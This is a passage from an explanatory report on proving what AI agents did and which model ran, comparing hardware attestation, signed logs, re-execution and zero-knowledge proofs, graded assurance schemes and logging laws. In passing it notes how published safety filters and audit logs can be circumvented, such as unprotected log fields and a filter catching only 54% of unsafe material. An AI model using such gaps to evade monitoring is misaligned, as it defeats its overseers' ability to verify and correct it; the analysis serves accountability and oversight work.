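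With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect 4-bit quantization, which compresses a model's weights so that it costs less to run. The operator does no extra computation, and the auditor processes the finished text in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it again. But the auditor needs the inputs, weights, settings and seed. A small change in temperature was also harder to detect when the operator and auditor used different GPUs. To reach 300 tokens, the auditor would have to pool six payment instructions of 50 tokens each. The method is therefore better at checking a service over a week than at proving which model made one payment.

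Comparing a system with a sound copy can also catch bugs that attestation misses. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug in Anthropic's service stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. If a company approved software with such a bug, the measurements would match their reference values and the attestation would pass, but the comparison would show that something was wrong.

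Checking every action would still take a lot of computation, so *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes recording hashes of the model's intermediate results and repeating a random sample that the operator can't predict. If an operator swaps the model for 1% of actions, and an auditor checks 300 at random with conclusive results, the chance of catching at least one swap is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single false action. If one payment out of 5,000 is false, checking 300 of them has only a 6% chance of finding it.

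Checks that follow fixed rules are easier to repeat. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which applies such rules before each action and records the exact version of every rule, so an auditor can reproduce the decision. This assumes that the signing keys are safe and that the agent could act on the outside world only through the enforcement service.

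### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof comes closest to replacing the chip, and it doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip maker. The operator rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing those numbers. Much of the work is proving that very long sums are correct. In one common method, the sumcheck protocol, checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds of questions and answers, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. Because the questions are random, an operator with a wrong total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

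Proving a model's output takes time, though less than it used to. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that an early system, zkLLM, took about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, or 13 minutes for a 2,000-token exchange. A newer system from the company Attestable handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, or about 38 seconds for the same exchange. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different models and hardware. Even 38 seconds is slow for an agent that makes thousands of payments, but it would be acceptable for proving a single payment disputed in court.

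Xia and colleagues suggest that the operator commit to the computation when it runs, which takes little compute, and produce a full proof only on demand. Unlike an attestation quote, the proof can be produced later, as long as the operator has kept the data needed for it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter version that reveals only selected values from inside the model. Committing to a whole run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. The lighter proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and checks less of the computation.

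Even a perfect proof covers only the computation specified in it. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider picks weights that make a large model do no more work than a tiny one. The proof is valid because the provider did run those weights. An auditor can detect this by comparing the committed weights with those the outside testers examined. A proof about the model also doesn't show that the payee filter ran afterwards, unless the proof covers the filter.

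The last alternative is on-site inspection. Inspectors can see who has the keys to the server room and whether the agent has a second route to the internet, which no record is likely to reveal. But they learn little about what ran on the days they weren't there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) add in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that developers won't open private agents to public audit and that agents on many platforms have no auditor whom everyone trusts. These objections are fair for a chatbot on a messaging service but weaker for a bank, which already has to let its supervisor inspect it.

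### What only the hardware shows

| Means of evidence | Has anyone changed the record since? | Did the action reach the other side? | Which model ran? | Which filter and recorder ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, chained log | Shows changes by outsiders | No | Operator's word | Operator's word |
| Public log | Shows changes | No | No | No |
| Receiver's receipt | Shows changes | Yes | No | No |
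| Outside custody | Shows changes after delivery | No | No | No |
| Running it again | No | No | Yes, with enough output | Only for fixed rules |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows changes to what it covers | No | Yes | Only if the proof covers them |
| Inspection | No | Sometimes | On the day | On the day |
| Hardware-backed record | Shows changes to what the chip signed | No | Yes, if measured | Yes, if measured |

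The last column is the only one where the hardware has no substitute. The hardware can show that a whole set of programs, including the filter and the recorder, was in place on an isolated machine when the agent acted. Rotzin, who sells the alternative, largely concedes this, saying that neither AFiR nor a zero-knowledge proof can show that the work happened inside a protected environment. The attestation also arrives quickly enough for a bank to refuse the payment, and the operator does not have to hand over its weights or its customers' data.

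So whether hardware attestation passes the necessity test depends on the dispute. If an auditor wants to know whether the money arrived, the bank's receipt is cheaper and better. If a customer suspects that a provider habitually serves a compressed model, re-running a sample of requests may be enough, as long as the auditor can get the weights. Hardware attestation is hard to replace when an outsider has to know, before or soon after a particular action, that an operator's private system had its safeguards running.

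### What the hardware costs

Jin and colleagues built a system for that last situation, in which a developer wants to prove that an agent's replies went through a published safety filter without publishing the agent. The filter and the code around it run in a TEE at Amazon's cloud service, which measures them. The private agent loads afterwards and is not measured. For each request, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the reply. The researchers changed the filter's code, the signed statement and the reply in separate trials, and the checks caught every change.

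Producing the signed statement took about 98 milliseconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. Running the model inside the TEE caused a larger delay because it added encryption and network steps. Generating a reply took an average of 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1 on one set of questions, and 2.4 instead of 1.9 on another. Chatbot users would hardly mind this delay. The times varied a lot between replies, so the averages are imprecise.

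Jin and colleagues also report an 18.5-fold rise in cost, which comes from comparing a very small server at $0.0104 an hour with a much larger one at $0.192. The TEE needed the larger server because the filter's whole software environment has to fit in memory. A company whose agent already ran on a server of that size would see a much smaller increase. Even for a company moving up from the small server, the increase is about $1,590 a year, or less than a tenth of a cent per payment for an agent that makes 5,000 payments a day.

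That money bought limited proof. The agent's model and the filter's model both ran on outside services, so the TEE proved which program called them but not which models answered. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test. A malicious developer can also study the published filter to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

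Running the model itself in a TEE requires a confidential GPU, and measurements of how much this slows inference vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4 to 8% of its throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on one H100 in Google's cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, throughput fell by about 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one, and requests took 21 to 27% longer. They advise companies to start by reserving 15 to 25% more capacity.

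On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured performance losses of only 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with some standard set-ups. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the low figure, but they explain the gap in some detail. The protected connection adds about 12 microseconds to every command that the main processor sends to the GPU. In a synthetic test, each step of text generation needed about 181 commands, and protection made the step 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the commands into one, the slowdown was 4%. Training on eight GPUs still lost 10 to 13% of its performance, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

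Overhead tends to be highest for small jobs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on NVIDIA's H200 was high for short inputs in small batches, and fell as the inputs and batches grew. A payment agent that occasionally sends one short request could therefore have a higher overhead than the figures reported for a busy chatbot. Asad and Grunseid left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine. None of these benchmarks includes the cost of staff to update the reference values after every software change, which may well exceed the cost of the computing.

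### A payment agent, with invented numbers

Suppose that a bank already keeps a signed log of what its payment agent does. Hardware proof is worth adding if

extra cost per action < chance of a dispute × loss × share of the loss averted

The last term counts only what the hardware prevents beyond what the signed log would prevent on its own. If the log alone would have settled the dispute, the share is zero.

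Every number in this example is invented. The bank's agent makes 5,000 payments a day of about £40 each. The hardware costs £20,000 a year more than the signed log, or 1.1 pence per payment. A larger server accounts for £2,000 of the extra cost, and an independent verifier and staff time account for the rest. One payment in 10,000 leads to a dispute, which costs £200 including the investigation, and the hardware averts 2% of that loss. The expected saving per payment is 0.0001 × £200 × 0.02, or 0.04 pence, so the bank would spend about 27 times what it saved.

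A few changes reverse the answer, and a few more reverse it again:

| Invented case | Extra cost per payment | Chance of dispute | Loss | Share averted | Expected saving | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 small payments a day | £0.011 | 1 in 10,000 | £200 | 2% | £0.0004 | No |
| 50 large payments a day | £1.10 | 1 in 1,000 | £250,000 | 2% | £5.00 | Yes |
| The same, with signed receipts from the receiving banks | £1.10 | 1 in 1,000 | £250,000 | 0.2% | £0.50 | No |
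| One large payment a day | £54.79 | 1 in 1,000 | £250,000 | 2% | £5.00 | No |

In the third case, the receipts settle most of the disputes, leaving fewer for the chip to resolve. In the fourth, a smaller bank has the same fixed costs but only 365 payments a year to spread them over. For the bank with 50 large payments a day, the break-even share is £1.10 ÷ £250, or about 0.44%, and the hardware pays for itself if it averts more than that. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share it averts in real disputes, which should depend heavily on whether the operator could gain from a false record.

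The formula also leaves out deterrence. If the chip discouraged model-swapping enough that disputes on large payments fell from 10 in 10,000 to 9, the bank's clients would avoid an average loss of £25 per payment, five times the saving in the table. This could be the strongest economic argument for the hardware, but nobody has measured the deterrent effect it depends on.

A favourable result doesn't by itself justify a legal requirement. If the bank pays for the chip and also bears the losses, it already has a financial reason to buy one without a rule. The case for a rule is stronger when the bank would pay the £1.10 and its clients would lose the £250,000.

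Somebody also has to supply the numbers, such as the chance of a dispute. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's risk levels come from an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, so providers and deployers still have to assess the concrete risks of their own systems. An operator that doesn't want the hardware can pick a low estimate of the chance of a dispute, and a company that sells the hardware can pick a high one. Before fixing a threshold, a regulator could reasonably require operators to report how many disputes they have and how each one ended.

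### Catastrophes without a known probability

This calculation does not work for disasters that have never happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent that makes small payments could start a £10 billion failure across the banking system, and that the hardware would avert 2% of the loss. At 1.1 pence per payment, the hardware would be worth buying if the chance of such a failure were above roughly 1 in 18 billion payments. The agent would need 10,000 years to make that many payments, so its record cannot show whether the chance is that high.

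A clean record can't show whether the requirement is worth its extra cost. When an event hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, we can usually say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/*n*. After a year and 1.8 million payments without a disaster, that upper limit is about 1 in 600,000. The expected saving could then be anything from nothing to £329 per payment, against an extra cost of 1.1 pence. Even this range is too precise, because the payments aren't independent. The company changes its software, and attackers look for conditions nobody has tried.

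A cheap precaution isn't necessarily worthwhile just because the possible loss is enormous. The same reasoning would justify every other cheap precaution, and a bank or a water company can't adopt them all. The benefit also depends on the share of the loss that the precaution would avert, which is the weakest estimate in the calculation. A record that investigators read after a flood can't prevent that flood. Hardware evidence can prevent a flood only if something checks it before the valve moves and blocks the command when the check fails.

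EU law allows precaution where the science is uncertain. Mougan and colleagues propose to reconcile this with proportionality by testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. This is reasonable for a model in a laboratory, where a failed test hurts nobody, but a regulator can't wait for enough catastrophic failures of water networks to estimate how often they happen. It has to judge how a disaster might unfold and which measure would interrupt it. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve from opening too far may be a better use of £20,000 than proof of which software tried to open it.

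## Requirements set by level

Few regulators will work through the bank's cost calculation for every AI system they oversee. A graded scheme avoids this by sorting systems in advance into a few levels, each with a fixed set of requirements. Several organisations have published such schemes, which differ in what changes from one level to the next.

### Microsoft's three levels

The levels in AGT, Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, are cumulative. At Baseline, the software must intercept every tool call before it happens and decide on it by fixed rules, so that the same request always gets the same answer. If an error stops it from applying the rules, it must refuse the call. It must also write its decisions to a hash-chained log. Standard adds a cryptographic identity for each agent, signed messages between agents, and a ban on giving a helper more authority than the agent itself has.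 At Advanced, the operator must seal the signing key in a TPM or a TEE rather than hold it only in software. When Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April, it encouraged companies to adopt it in steps, starting with the rules and adding identity once they had several agents.

The hardware at the top level mainly protects the key. To claim the Advanced level, an operator also submits a measurement from the chip, but Microsoft doesn't list the model's weights among the things to measure. The company in the payment example could swap its model and still meet every listed requirement, unless someone chose to measure the model file. Microsoft presents TRACE, whose records identify the model, as the next step.

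The Baseline log also has gaps. In Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, each entry's hash covers the action, its data and its outcome, but not the optional fields for the approver and the version of the rules. Microsoft warns that someone could alter those fields without breaking the chain, and plans to protect them in version 1.1. An auditor checking who approved a payment would be relying on an unprotected field, unless the operator had copied the approver's name into the protected data.

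The software also queues events for export to other systems, up to 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, it discards the oldest event to avoid delaying the agent. This is sensible for a dashboard but bad for evidence, and it is the opposite of Keita and Homan's condition that no action takes effect until a record of it exists.

Microsoft also matches its levels to laws and standards:

| Law or standard | Minimum level, according to Microsoft |
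|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (risk management) and Article 12 (logging) | Baseline |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Standard |
| DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' computer systems, Article 9 | Standard |
| SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies | Standard |
| HIPAA, the US law on health data | Standard |
| FedRAMP High and IL-4+, for US government cloud services | Advanced |
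| EU AI Act and DORA "with hardware proof" | Advanced, plus TRACE |

Microsoft made this mapping, calls it "indicative", and leaves the decision to each customer's lawyers. That is sensible, because some rows are doubtful. Microsoft describes Article 12 as requiring "tamper-evident logging", but the article requires only automatic logging. Microsoft also puts human oversight at Standard because the software can pause an action for a person's approval, but Baseline already requires that ability. The last row is for customers who want hardware proof, which Article 12 doesn't mention.

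### Depth, trust and timing

In their draft framework for MITRE, Spina and colleagues vary three requirements instead of using a single scale: how deeply somebody checks the machine, whose word the relying party accepts, and how often the checks happen.

The draft has three depth profiles. *Hardware* covers only the platform and shows that a program runs in a genuine TEE with known firmware. *Workload* adds the software, including the model file and the configuration of any safety filter. *Full* adds continuous checks on the operating system's core and on how programs behave while they run. Spina and colleagues suggest Workload for companies that mainly need to meet compliance rules, and Full for high-security AI.

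The relying party separately declares a "provider trust stance". A provider-inclusive party accepts evidence that reaches it through the chip maker's certificates, the cloud company or a checking service run by the chip maker. A provider-independent party accepts only evidence that comes through the certificates. A provider-limited party falls between the two and chooses which services to accept. The draft suggests the inclusive stance for most companies that rent cloud machines, and the independent stance for members of the public, who didn't choose the cloud company.

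Depth and trust are independent because a gain in one can't make up for a weakness in the other. If an auditor thinks the cloud company might lie, checking the running programs every minute won't help when the auditor has only that company's word that the TEE underneath them is genuine. Likewise, even trustworthy certificates from the chip maker provide no information about a model file that nobody measured. Three depths and three stances give nine combinations, so a deployment might be declared "Workload Depth, Provider-Independent". A single scale would force a buyer who needed only greater depth or only a stronger trust stance to pay for both. One round of evidence from the same machine can also serve several relying parties with different stances.

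The default interval between checks is 60 seconds. The operator can change the interval but must disclose it. The system should mark a machine as failed if it hasn't reported for twice the interval. At the default setting that is two minutes, in which an agent that makes 5,000 payments a day could make about seven. For industrial equipment such as the water valve, Spina and colleagues advise matching the interval to the control cycle, because checking more often adds no security and may disrupt the timing. The interval is less independent than the other two choices, because most evidence about the platform and the software changes only when something starts or loads, so frequent checks are useful mainly at Full depth.

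The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) shows why a rule can't just require "level 2". At the Consortium's Level 1, a company moves its software into a protected virtual machine, but nobody checks the attestation. At Level 2, other systems check the virtual machine, but not the applications inside it, before they release keys or data to it, and an administrator may still be able to log in and change things. Only Level 3 measures the application itself, and it also removes login access. MITRE's second profile, by contrast, already covers the application and the model. The Consortium's Level 3 also restricts logging to prevent leaks, so an operator at that level might have the strongest proof of which software ran but the least detailed record of what it did.

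### Levels for people and for secrecy

NIST has long experience grading proof of people's identities. Its guidelines for government websites once had a single scale. According to NIST's *Change Log*, a later edition split it to treat the strength of a login separately from confidence in who the person is. An anonymous tip line, for example, might need to confirm that the same informant has returned without learning their name. The guidelines now have separate three-level scales for proof of identity, logins, and logins that one organisation vouches for to another.

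NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* begins by assessing the harm an impostor could do, for each group of users. At a water treatment plant, the technicians who run the equipment, the auditors and the system administrators get separate assessments. A regulator could grade AI agents in the same way, and ask for more proof from an agent that moves a valve than from one that only reads the flow meters.

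The organisation then considers the harm the check itself might do, such as shutting out people entitled to use the service. It can replace a required control with another if it records its reasons, how the two compare and what risk remains. It can also lower a level because of cost, but it has to record that too. The final levels on the three scales don't have to match.

The precedent has limits as a model for AI agents. NIST says its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) don't explicitly address machines logging in to other machines, or software acting for a person through another program's interface, and agents do both. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, urged NIST in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to develop levels for agents that correspond to NIST's login levels for people. The top login level requires a key that can't leave its device, much as Microsoft's Advanced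 level does. Copying that level would give agents well-protected keys, but a bank would still not know which model was using the key.

The Confidential Computing Consortium proposed a "Level X" of "Confidential AI" to the US government but didn't say what the other levels would be. Level X concerns the secrecy of users' data. Secrecy needs its own scale because a provider could reach Level X and keep no record of its agents' actions, and a system that handles very private data may do nothing that anyone would later need to prove.

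### A hospital's imaging model and a shopping assistant

Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark possible bleeding on brain scans. A medical regulator cleared one version, and the hospital must show that it is running that version.

Microsoft's scheme fits this case badly. It governs agents that call tools, whereas the imaging model takes in a scan and returns a marked copy. Microsoft's mapping assigns HIPAA to the Standard level, but its summary of the levels assigns "regulated industries" to Advanced, so an American hospital could fall under either. Neither level would establish which version of the model ran, which the hospital has to show.

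MITRE's Workload profile suits the hospital better, because it checks the model file and the publisher's signature on it. The correct hash should come from the manufacturer's file for the cleared version, not from the hospital. If the regulator or the patients have to rely on the result, the independent stance makes sense, since they didn't choose the hospital's cloud company. A model normally changes when somebody installs an update, so checking at every load would catch a wrong version. Checks every minute would mostly guard against intruders, which is also a good reason to have them.

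The shopping assistant runs on a phone and orders groceries, up to £80 a week. If it buys the wrong thing, the customer can usually get a refund, and the shop's receipt shows what it ordered. Baseline is enough, because the software would enforce the spending limit and log each order. If the assistant negotiated with shops' own agents, Standard would help establish which agent was which. MITRE's draft has no suitable level, since even its lowest profile assumes a TEE. A legislator who adopted the MITRE profiles would have to add a level below them for signed logs and receipts.

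| | Hospital imaging model | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's level | Standard or Advanced, plus TRACE to identify the model | Baseline, or Standard if it deals with other agents |
| MITRE's depth | Workload | Below the lowest profile |
| Whose word to accept | The chip maker's certificates, if outsiders rely on the result | Not applicable |
| When to check | Whenever the model loads | Not applicable |

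The assistant is placed low because a dispute over £30 of groceries doesn't justify making every app sign its orders with hardware, not because phones lack the hardware. C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about origin to photos and videos, already uses a graded scheme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes its two security levels, which lead towards hardware-backed proof. Google reports that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones reached the higher level with the help of the phone's security chip. A shopping app on such a phone could probably sign its orders in a similar way, and its maker might want to.

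### Operators who choose a lower level

An operator that saves money at a lower level will look for reasons to be placed there. In Microsoft's programme, operators run the tests themselves and submit the results. One passage in MITRE's draft has the relying party declare a depth, but another leaves the choice to the implementer, based on its own risk tolerance.

Even a careful company can overstate how well it meets a standard. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's toolkit with an outside framework for trustworthy agents. It counts all 15 requirements in the first three areas as met but marks five of them as partial, so a buyer who saw only the total would not know about the five. Microsoft says clearly that this is a self-assessment and not an audit.

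A regulator can take the choice of level away from the operator by publishing a list of uses with a level for each, and a customer can do so by writing the level into the contract. No regulator can examine every system, so it would also need spot checks and fines. In the invented bank example, the hardware cost £20,000 a year more than a signed log. If the regulator checks one operator in 20 each year and always spots a false classification, the fine has to exceed £400,000 for cheating to lose money on average (0.05 × £400,000 = £20,000). If the regulator misses half the false classifications among the operators it checks, the fine has to exceed £800,000.

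Classification by an outsider has the opposite weakness, because someone who doesn't pay for the hardware may demand too much of it. NIST's procedure for replacing a control is a good remedy. For instance, the hospital might propose that the manufacturer compare the installed file with the cleared one every night. The hospital would have to explain what this check would miss, such as a swap that somebody reversed before the comparison.

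### Splitting a task to stay under a threshold

Three levels have two boundaries between them, and an operator can try to stay just below either. Adding up payments by account counters the simplest trick, splitting a large payment into smaller ones, but the period matters too. If the limit is £10,000 per calendar month, an agent can pay £9,000 on 31 March and another £9,000 on 1 April. A rolling 30-day total would catch this.

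An operator can also split the work between agents, so that one with strong proof plans a payment and a helper with only a Baseline log sends it. Microsoft's rule against passing on extra authority wouldn't prevent this, because the helper doesn't need any. A helper should therefore need at least as much proof as the agent that gave it the job. MITRE applies similar reasoning to GPUs, failing the whole machine if one GPU fails.

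These rules work only if somebody can see all the pieces. An operator that spreads its payments over six banks may stay below the limit at each one without any of them noticing. The regulator would need access to the operator's own combined log, but an operator that is deliberately splitting payments has a reason to leave some out. The banks' receipts could expose the missing payments if the regulator can match those receipts to one operator.

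### Levels mistaken for safety ratings

A level describes only how much an outsider can verify, but a name such as "Advanced" can lead buyers to think that the AI is better. A dangerous agent could qualify for the highest level because, as *AI Identity* points out, neither a TEE nor an audit trail can verify that an agent's purpose was legitimate.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of transparency for confidential-computing systems and reports a study of more than 800 non-experts. Greater transparency made participants more comfortable, but some had misconceptions about what it meant. Their comfort may be justified if the question is whether a cloud company can read their data, but it would be misplaced if they took the level as a promise that a shopping assistant gives good advice.

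The hardware behind the highest levels is also open to doubt. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence.

Labels could reduce the confusion by stating what was checked. "Model file checked at loading, chip maker's certificates only" is clumsy, but it is unlikely to be mistaken for a safety award. Abbreviations are more confusing than names. In NIST's guidelines, AAL3 is the strongest kind of login. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses AAL for "AI Assurance Level" and proposes levels AAL-1 to AAL-4 for audits of AI developers, ranging from short audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If a contract required "AAL-3", it could be unclear which scale applied.

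### Uses that change after classification

A level is assigned for the use expected at the time. The shopping assistant's maker might later let it order prescription medicines or move money between savings accounts. NIST expects organisations to repeat their assessment when a service gains new functions, but an operator may forget or prefer not to.

A TRACE record includes a hash of the rules that apply to the agent, so if those rules include the list of permitted purchases, adding medicines to the list changes the hash. The regulator could require that any such change suspends the old classification until somebody reviews it. Minor edits would also change the hash, so the requirement would have to exempt changes that don't add a tool, raise a limit or affect a new group of people.

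Hashes will not reveal every change of use. If the regulator cleared the imaging model for adults and the hospital starts using it on children, the model file, software and settings may all stay the same, and the attestation would then pass on every scan. Software could compare the patient's age in the scan's data with the cleared range, but only if somebody had thought of that in advance. Regular reviews of how staff use the system are more likely to find uses that nobody anticipated.

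While a classification is in doubt, the system should default to the higher level, because an operator who was classified too high has only paid for some unnecessary hardware, whereas attestation quotes that were never collected can't be recovered later. This default could turn into a uniform mandate if reviews take years, so the regulator should have a deadline, perhaps 60 days. After that, the operator's own documented classification should apply until the regulator replaces it.

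## What different jurisdictions require and whose hardware they trust

So far, these levels are mostly proposals from companies and engineers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that make AI companies keep logs or report incidents, but none requires hardware attestation of those records. A legislature that wanted to add such a requirement would also have to decide which chipmakers to trust. A bank in Frankfurt can rely on an attestation quote from a server in Singapore only if it trusts the company that made the chip, which is probably American.

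### The EU's logging rules

Under the European Commission's text of Article 12, high-risk systems will need automatic logs that help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those systems must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. None of these fields identifies the version of the software that found the match.

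Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, and other laws may require longer. Financial firms can file the logs with the records they already keep for their regulators. A loan applicant who sued a bank after eight months might find that the bank had deleted the relevant entries after six. The auditor in the payment example also arrived after eight months, but the Act wouldn't have required the company to keep that log at all, because paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use.

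The article, whose author is developing a tool that signs agents' logs, points out that Article 12 doesn't say "tamper-proof" and argues that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it unnoticed. That overstates the problem, because a court can check an ordinary log against emails, bank statements and testimony. Still, an operator could comply with Article 12 and have no proof to offer a regulator who suspects it of rewriting entries.

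These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

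If a system is on the market before its compliance date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and does not change its design may never need Article 12's logs for it.

The regulation also gives the EU's AI Office new powers over companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, with exceptions that include some systems from banks and the police. The Office can enter their premises, copy their records and order them to keep any data it needs for its assessment. It can therefore obtain a log that an operator would rather not share, but the operator has no general duty to prove the log is genuine.

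### What the logging standards add

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament note, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Two draft standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner IEC write the technical specification, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) ties it to the Act. This division of labour follows a 1991 cooperation agreement. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and EN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. CEN plans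 to publish EN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international text, allows operators to build the logging component in software, hardware or both. Each organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity. The draft lists checks for tampering only among the things that logging "can include". However, the provider must document, where applicable, what the system does when the log's memory is full. A company using Microsoft's toolkit, which discards the oldest event when its export queue is full, might at least have to disclose that.

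The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, comes closer to giving a reason to use attestation. It explains in a note to its definitions that traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose and was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". The operator's own log is weak evidence of the version, and a measurement of the model file would be much better. The note doesn't require a measurement, but a regulator could use the note to ask how the log supports the operator's claim about the version.

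CEN also makes the requirements depend on the possible harm. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months. But harm here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it could lead to one of those. A client's permanent loss of £250,000 through a payment agent's mistake might not count. The draft has a separate clause on protecting logs, where a hardware requirement would naturally fit, and the text can still change before publication.

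### American laws and the NIST project

The most relevant US federal work is voluntary. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) set out a possible NIST project on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. They asked the public whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. They also asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intentions, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation.

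The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. The planned guide would show companies how to build an example system from products already on the market, so even if it firmly recommended hardware, it would not bind anyone unless a law or contract referred to it.

The project's initial scope also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, for which attestation would be most useful. Booth and colleagues want to start with agents that a company can see and control internally, and address external ones later. Their list of candidate standards mostly covers logins and permissions. It includes SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give a program a cryptographic identity after checking it, but not the IETF's RATS architecture for checking remote machines.

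The three state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they don't cover most operators, such as a bank or a water company that runs someone else's model. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, the period starts when the company learns of the incident, so poor records may delay the deadline.

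Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who visits once a year could use proof of what ran on the other days. But LaRoche's complaint that the state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep applies here too, so a developer could offer the auditor ordinary logs.

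### The UK, Singapore and China

The UK government's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators and gave them five broad principles to apply. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells operators to log what their systems and users do, and developers to release hashes of the model components they share with others. A verifier could use those hashes as reference values, but the code doesn't require a chip that measures the model.

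Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to keep people accountable for what it does. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't oblige anyone to use particular hardware.

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the EU's. Amendments in force since January 2026 added provisions on AI and extended the law's reach abroad (Kurtz and Krawiecka, *Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

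A Chinese standard for ordinary computer systems, GB/T 22239-2019, comes close to graded attestation. It sorts systems into levels by the damage their failure could do. At the lowest level, an operator may use a root of trust to check the start-up code and system programs. Higher levels extend the checks to configuration settings and applications, then add checks while the applications run, with the results going to a central security team as audit records. All of this is optional, because the standard uses the word for "may", and the standard wasn't written for AI agents. But it shows that a government can write levels like these into general security rules without waiting for an AI law.

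### Industries that already need a chip

Some sector rules already require hardware-protected keys. Since 2020, German tax law has required electronic cash registers to have a certified security device that signs every sale. The requirement is the same for a €1 coffee and a €1,000 television. The device makes it hard to change a recorded sale later, but it can't detect a sale that the cashier never entered. Germany therefore also requires shops to give customers a receipt, so that someone outside the shop has a copy.

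EU law requires most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records driving time and signs the data with keys that the driver can't reach. The European Commission's research centre runs the authority at the top of the certificate chain. Non-EU countries that have joined a UN road transport agreement use the same authority, so a police officer in one country can check a lorry from another.

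These rules are encouraging for supporters of a mandate, but they cover devices with narrow jobs and software that rarely changes. A public authority can test each type of cash register device once and certify it for years. An AI company may change its agent's software every week, and each change alters the measurements that a verifier has to check. Also, a public body vouches for tachographs, while private companies vouch for the AI chips they sell.

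### Who holds the root keys

A verifier accepts a chip's signature because the chip's maker has certified the chip's key with its own root key. The verifier has to take that root key on trust.

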